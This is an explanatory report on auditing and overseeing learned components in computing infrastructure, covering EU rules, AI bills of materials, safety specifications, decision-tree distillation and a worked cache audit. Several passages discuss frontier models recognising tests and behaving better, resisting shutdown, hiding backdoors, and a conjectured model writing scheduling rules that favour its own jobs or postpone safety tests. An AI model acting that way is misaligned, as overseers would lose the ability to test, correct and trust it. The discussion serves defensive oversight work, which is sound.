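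The AI Act's own definition is much narrower here, because disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". A cloud outage that engineers repair in three hours is reversible, so it would count only if it met another criterion, such as causing a death or serious damage to property.

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, requires banks and other financial firms to report major technology incidents. Whether an incident is major depends on criteria such as the number of clients affected, the duration and the economic impact. DORA also gives European supervisors powers over technology suppliers that they designate as critical, and in November 2025 they designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can therefore examine how these companies manage technology risks without first deciding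 whether a scheduler is AI.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products, such as a router or a database that a company sells. Its main requirements start in December 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. If a commercial database contained a learned index that an attacker could crash with a few hundred insertions, the manufacturer would have to treat the flaw like any other vulnerability.

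These laws cover sudden, visible failures better than slow ones. A learned cache that makes every page 200 milliseconds slower for a year would probably never cross the NIS2 thresholds for availability. The reports also don't have to include more detail about the rule behind an outage than public post-mortems do, so a regulator could receive hundreds of them and still not know whether written or learned rules fail more often.

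## Which oversight practices for AI carry over

An operator can borrow oversight practices from AI developers without waiting for a law to require them. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) test how their models behave, try to explain that behavior, and keep a way to shut the models off. Much of this work concerns *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. There is a reasonable argument that a cache needs none of this work.

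### The argument that alignment doesn't apply

The argument is that ordinary engineering should be enough because a learned cache or scheduler has no goals, has no model of the people who oversee it, and can take only a few kinds of action.

There is no public evidence that a learned component inside computing infrastructure has deceived its operators or planned anything, and it is hard to see how one could. Aurora, the learned congestion controller, receives 30 measurements, none of which could indicate whether anyone is watching it.

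*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) summarises three reasons why experts fear advanced AI: people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, a more intelligent system would have the advantage in a conflict of interests, and a system may fail to adopt even a well-specified goal. People can also misspecify what they want from a cache, though a cache can't have a conflict of interests with anyone.

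A wrong proxy score can do the same harm whether or not the component has goals. Saxena and colleagues point out that it may be hard to express every bad state of an operating system in such a score. A generated Linux scheduler almost stopped 44 threads because its score counted only the other 11.

The premise about overseers matters mostly for testing. Researchers worry that a frontier model could recognise a test and behave better during it. A frozen cache network gives the same output for the same inputs whether or not it is being tested, so an auditor can replay a decision as often as necessary. Replaying decisions doesn't help with distribution shift, however. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume such shifts will happen, partly because people respond to the system. They cite human drivers, who may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used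 to them. Similarly, if a learned scheduler favours short tasks, programmers will start splitting up their long ones.

A narrow set of actions limits the kinds of harm a component can do, but not always the amount. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Aurora that can at most halve or double its sending rate at each decision, but ten halvings in a row divide the rate by 1,024. A narrow set of actions limits harm much better in LLVM's inlining network, because no sequence of the network's choices can change what a program computes.

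Ordinary engineering is nearly enough if it covers misstated objectives and new conditions. But ordinary code review assumes that somebody wrote the rule for a reason and can explain it. For a learned component, there may be no such person, so some practices from AI oversight are worth having.

### Finding the components

An operator first has to know which learned components it runs. Many software companies already keep a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the parts in a program, so they can quickly tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for machine-learning models, including fields for training data and known limitations.

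In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 (2026) countries published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The agencies call such a list "not sufficient" by itself, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, and want companies to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

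Whether a cache rule counts as AI matters less for a software bill of materials (SBOM) than it does under the AI Act. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency issued in July with partners from many countries, covers software in general. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) confirms that the guidance applies to all software, including AI software and software as a service.

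A bill of materials typically lists packages and models that exist as separate items, so it can miss learned components built into other software. For example, a scan for model files could miss LLVM's inlining network, which is compiled into LLVM, and Google's scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, which is a few lines of code in Borg.

It would be better to list decision points, the places where a host system calls a policy. For each one, the operator would record:

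- the rule that the component replaced
- the data and the proxy score behind it
- whether it still learns in use
- the fallback, and who is responsible for the component

Reconstructing this for old code would be slow, so engineers should record it when they install the component.

### Writing down what is wanted

When a search writes the rule, people still decide its purpose. In PolicySmith, the search system that Dwivedula and colleagues built, an engineer supplies the goal and a list of constraints. For example, a congestion controller for the Linux kernel must not use floating-point arithmetic, locks or unbounded loops, and a cache rule must not scan the whole cache for each decision.

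Besides those constraints on how the program runs, a specification has to state which results are acceptable. For a cache, it could limit the data fetched from the origin servers, the processor time used, and how much worse service gets for any one customer.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that software could often derive the measure to monitor from the reward function. This is convenient, but the monitor would then miss whatever the reward leaves out. If the reward doesn't account for 44 threads, the monitor won't either. At least some of the monitored properties should come from other sources, such as customers' contracts or the causes of past outages.

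The most ambitious form of this practice is *guaranteed safe AI*, the research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

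For a cache, the world model would describe how requests arrive and how fast the disks respond. The specification could require that misses never demand more data than the origin servers can deliver.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because tests can miss serious faults. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its protections within a day of its release. Infrastructure is in some ways easier to start with, since many of its neural networks are small and take numbers as inputs. But the guarantee is only as good as the world model, which is meant to cover every relevant future effect. The proofs about congestion controllers described earlier did not use a full world model.

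Saxena and colleagues cite the guaranteed safe AI programme in their paper on guardrails, which are runtime monitors for operating systems. They class it among general approaches to machine-learning safety and describe their own framework as tailored to people who work on operating systems. The two approaches also differ in that guaranteed safe AI seeks assurance before a system runs, relative to a model of the world, while a guardrail checks the real machine as it runs. An operator could use both. For example, if a proof depends on a link's capacity staying between 10 and 100 megabits per second, a guardrail can check that it does.

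Behavioural tests need the least adaptation. An operator can replay recent traffic held out from training, search for harmful inputs and deliberately introduce faults. The tests should cover everything in the specification, not just the metric the component already does well on.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

Tests show what a policy does, and inspection tries to explain why. One approach is *distillation*, which trains a simple model to copy a complicated one. In Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, the simple model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. Their system, Metis, works like this:

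1. It runs the network and records each situation and the network's decision.
2. It trains a tree on these examples. Where the tree's choices lead somewhere new, the network takes over and supplies more examples.
3. It resamples the examples so that situations where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
4. It prunes the tree to a size that the operator chooses.

The weight of a situation *s* in the resampling is proportional to

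*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward that the network can expect from that situation and min *Q*(*s*, *a*) is what it can expect after the worst possible action. Take Pensieve, the video-resolution policy. Suppose that with almost no video in the buffer, the expected reward is 40 and the worst choice would reduce it to −160. The weight is 200. With a full buffer, the figures might be 60 and 50, for a weight of 10. The tree then sees the dangerous situation 20 times as often.

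The tree for Pensieve had up to 200 endpoints and made the same decision as the network 84.3% of the time, a share called the explanation's *fidelity*. Fidelity was 93.6% for AuTO, which schedules data flows in a data centre. The trees' average performance stayed within 0.6% of the network's for Pensieve and within 2% for AuTO, so most of the disagreements probably did little harm.

Meng and colleagues used Metis to investigate and repair a fault in Pensieve, which rarely picked two of its six video qualities. On a steady link of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always 2,850, but Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. They added more examples of those two qualities and trained a new tree, which beat the original network by about 1% on average.

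For an auditor, 84.3% agreement is not very high, because the tree differs from the network on about one decision in six, and those could include the decision that caused an incident. The operator can avoid this problem by replacing the network with the tree. The explanation is then exact, and AuTO's tree also made decisions nearly 27 times faster than the network. However, Meng and colleagues caution that the trees may cope less well with unfamiliar conditions. AuTO's tree also has 2,000 endpoints, and nobody is likely to read them all.

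### Shortcuts behind a good score

A decision tree can also show that a model does well for a bad reason. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces Trustee, a tool built for this purpose that works with any model that returns predictions. Trustee repeatedly trains trees on samples of the data, picks the one that agrees most with the others, and keeps only the branches that cover the most inputs. On seven published models, the trees' fidelity to the original model was at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

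One of those models detects traffic that passes through a virtual private network (VPN). It reads the first 784 bytes of a recorded connection, and its designers had reported nearly perfect results. Trustee reproduced all the model's decisions with a tree of only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49.

The ordinary recordings began with an extra header that most of the VPN recordings lacked, so everything after it was in a different position. Byte 49 was a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the others. The model could use those bytes to tell the two sets of recordings apart without learning anything about VPN traffic.

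Jacobs and colleagues then changed the bytes in the VPN recordings and tested the model again. The F1 score combines false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect model scores 1:

| Bytes changed | Model's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes would have made the tree misclassify every VPN recording, but the model did as well as before because it could use other shortcuts in the same headers. So the tree had perfect fidelity but gave the wrong account of how the model decided, although it led the researchers to the right suspicion. Fidelity on recorded data can't distinguish between two explanations that always agree in that data, so an auditor has to change the suspicious input and rerun the model.

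Finding a shortcut shows that a model is unreliable, but Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unreliable even when none is found. Most of their examples classify traffic rather than manage resources, but a cache could easily have the same kind of fault, for instance if its network relied on how a company happens to number its files.

### Explanations in an engineer's terms

Trees get hard to follow when a decision depends on patterns over time. For one learned video controller, Trustee's tree had 195 questions, and even the pruned version had 61. Patel and colleagues' system, Agua, explains decisions with *concepts* such as "rapidly increasing latency". A language model proposes the concepts from a survey of the field, and the operator edits the list. The list for congestion control had eight concepts.

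To train the explainer, a language model describes each recorded input in words, and software scores how closely each description matches each concept. Agua then learns a function δ that estimates these scores from *h*(*x*), the controller's internal representation of an input *x*. The last step is a weighted sum,

*y* = *W*ᵀδ(*h*(*x*)) + *b*,

where *y* approximates the controller's output and the weights *W* show how much each concept contributed. No language model is involved when Agua explains a decision.

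Patel and colleagues report these fidelities:

| Controller | Trustee's full tree | Agua |
|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | 0.946 | 0.983 |
| Congestion control (Aurora) | 0.215 | 0.936 |
| Attack detection | 0.991 | 1.000 |

They also used Agua to debug Aurora, whose throughput swung widely on a stable link. Agua indicated that the controller kept detecting rapidly increasing latency. The researchers gave it the average latency as an extra input and a longer history, and throughput then stayed close to the link's capacity. But they changed two training settings at the same time, so the repair doesn't prove that the explanation was correct.

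High fidelity doesn't show that the concepts match the controller's actual reasons either. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst tried to measure this match in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*. They calculated that Agua's concepts account for only 9–13% of the variation in the models' internal representations, or about 58–76% when they kept only the largest patterns of variation.

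Neither result is strong evidence. The researchers report 3,096 internal dimensions for all three models, but the published version of Aurora has only 48 hidden neurons, so they may have measured the text descriptions used in training rather than the controller. The higher figures are inflated because almost any eight concepts can account for eight patterns, whatever the concepts mean.

Patel and colleagues say Agua can't give exact guarantees. It also doesn't work on decision trees or on gradient-boosted models, which combine many small trees and are a common choice for fast predictions. For a cache network that scores one item at a time from six features, a distilled tree is probably the better tool. A short generated rule needs neither Agua nor a distilled tree.

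### Someone who can switch it off

Safety researchers ask whether an advanced AI system might resist being shut down. A learned cache won't resist, but its operators may still fail to turn it off because one team may train the model, another may run the host system, and the engineer on duty overnight may belong to neither. Each component needs a named owner, and whoever is on duty needs the authority and access to turn it off without waiting for the owner.

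The switch must also work when the component is misbehaving. Suppose a monitoring program runs as an ordinary task under a learned scheduler. If the scheduler starves some tasks, the monitor may be one of them, in which case it will never report the starvation. An operator can avoid this by running the monitor on a reserved processor core or by triggering it with a hardware timer.

### When a frontier model writes the rules

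The argument that these components have no goals doesn't apply to whoever wrote them. Until recently, that was a person or a training program, but it can now be an AI model. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers spent the same number of hours reviewing code, each line would get about 1/45 as much review time.

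Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from the company's own models.

These figures make it plausible that a frontier model writes rules for the machines that will train its successors. They don't show that Claude has written a scheduler or a cache policy for Anthropic's training clusters, because they don't break the code down by purpose. The clearest documented case is at Google. Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, found a better rule for dividing up a large calculation used to train Gemini, and that the rule shortened training by 1%.

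It is conjecture that a model would use this position to help itself, for example by hiding a rule that favours its own jobs. There is no public evidence that one has. A badly specified score could do harm even without such intent. Suppose a lab has 10,000 graphics processors and scores scheduling rules by how busy they keep the processors. Training keeps its processors 98% busy, while safety tests, which run in short bursts, keep theirs 60% busy. If the tests get 500 processors and training gets the rest, the average falls from 98% to 96.1%. A search for high-scoring rules would therefore tend to select ones that postpone the safety tests, and the company might release a model before they finish.

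Published safety frameworks, in which labs set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities, rarely if ever mention scheduling rules that a model writes for a computing cluster. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the 2023 version of Anthropic's framework, which ranks models by whether they could help with catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons, or act autonomously. A scheduling rule can do neither. System cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, cover tests of the model itself. A rule the model wrote can therefore be left out of both documents even if it affects how the lab tests the next model.

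Companies have long had to guard against careless or dishonest programmers, which is why a second person reviews important code. Review also works when a model writes the code, but only if the reviewer is independent of the author. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of two redundant components that fail independently. If an author and a reviewer each miss one serious fault in 100, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. If the same model does both jobs, it may miss the same faults twice, and the combined rate could stay close to one in 100.

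The form of the component matters too. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that someone can hide a backdoor in a neural network that is extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Hiding one in seven lines of arithmetic is much harder. A lab that lets a model write its infrastructure could require short, readable rules and keep the scoring program and the monitors where that model can't edit them. The inventory of components should mark the rules that a search selected by score, because those may have exploited a gap in the scoring. Listing every component that a language model wrote would no longer help much at a company where models wrote most of the code.

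### An audit of a learned cache

Consider a hypothetical company that stores photos and videos for business customers. Its engineers want to replace LRU on 200 cache servers with a small neural network that they retrain every night. In trials, the hit rate rose from 94% to 95%. An auditor from another department asks for the following:

| Question | Evidence requested | Finding that would stop deployment |
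|---|---|---|
| What can the network do? | The code that calls it | It can remove a file that is still in use |
| What is it meant to achieve? | The specification and the training score | The score rises while the real cost rises too |
| Whom does it serve badly? | Hit rates for each customer on unused logs | A customer gets less than the contract promises |
| Why does it evict what it does? | The network and its training data | It depends on something that is about to change |
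| What happens after retraining? | The checks that run each night | A new network goes live unchecked |
| Who can turn it off? | A rehearsal during a night shift | Nobody on duty can do it |

The first answer is satisfactory. The network only ranks files, and ordinary code skips any that are in use.

In the second case, the training score is the hit rate, but the company pays for the data it fetches from its origin servers. Out of a million requests, LRU misses 60,000 with an average size of 1 MB, for a total of 60 GB. The network misses only 50,000, but it has learned to keep many small files instead of large ones, so its average miss is 1.5 MB and the total is 75 GB. Despite its better hit rate, the network would increase the company's origin traffic by 25%.

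The logs also show that one customer's hit rate would fall from 90% to 60%, below the 80% promised in the contract. That customer sends 2% of all requests, so the loss would lower the overall rate by just 0.6 percentage points, and the trial report didn't mention it.

The auditor next distils the network into a decision tree, which matches 91% of its decisions. The tree first checks whether a file's ID number is above a certain value. The company numbers files in the order they arrive, so the network has probably learned that recent uploads are popular. That would be harmless, except that the company plans to switch to random IDs next month. The tree might be misleading, so the auditor tests the network itself by rerunning it on a copy of the logs with the IDs shuffled. Its hit rate drops to 88%, well below LRU's.

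The nightly checks reject any new network whose hit rate is lower than the previous one's. They would have missed all these faults. In the rehearsal, the engineer on duty finds the switch but lacks permission to use it.

Any of these findings except the first would be enough to stop the deployment. The tree's 91% fidelity would not be enough, because the auditor used the tree only to decide what to test. The lack of a formal proof wouldn't be enough either, since LRU also has no proof for this traffic and the host system already prevents the worst errors.

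The engineers remove the ID from the inputs, train on missed data instead of missed requests, set a minimum hit rate for each customer, and give the night shift access to the switch. The new network has a lower hit rate than the first one, 94.5%, but it misses 52 GB per million requests, 13% less than LRU. The auditor repeats the replay, the customer comparison and the inspection on the new network. The company then adds the replay and the customer comparison to the nightly checks and installs the network on ten servers.
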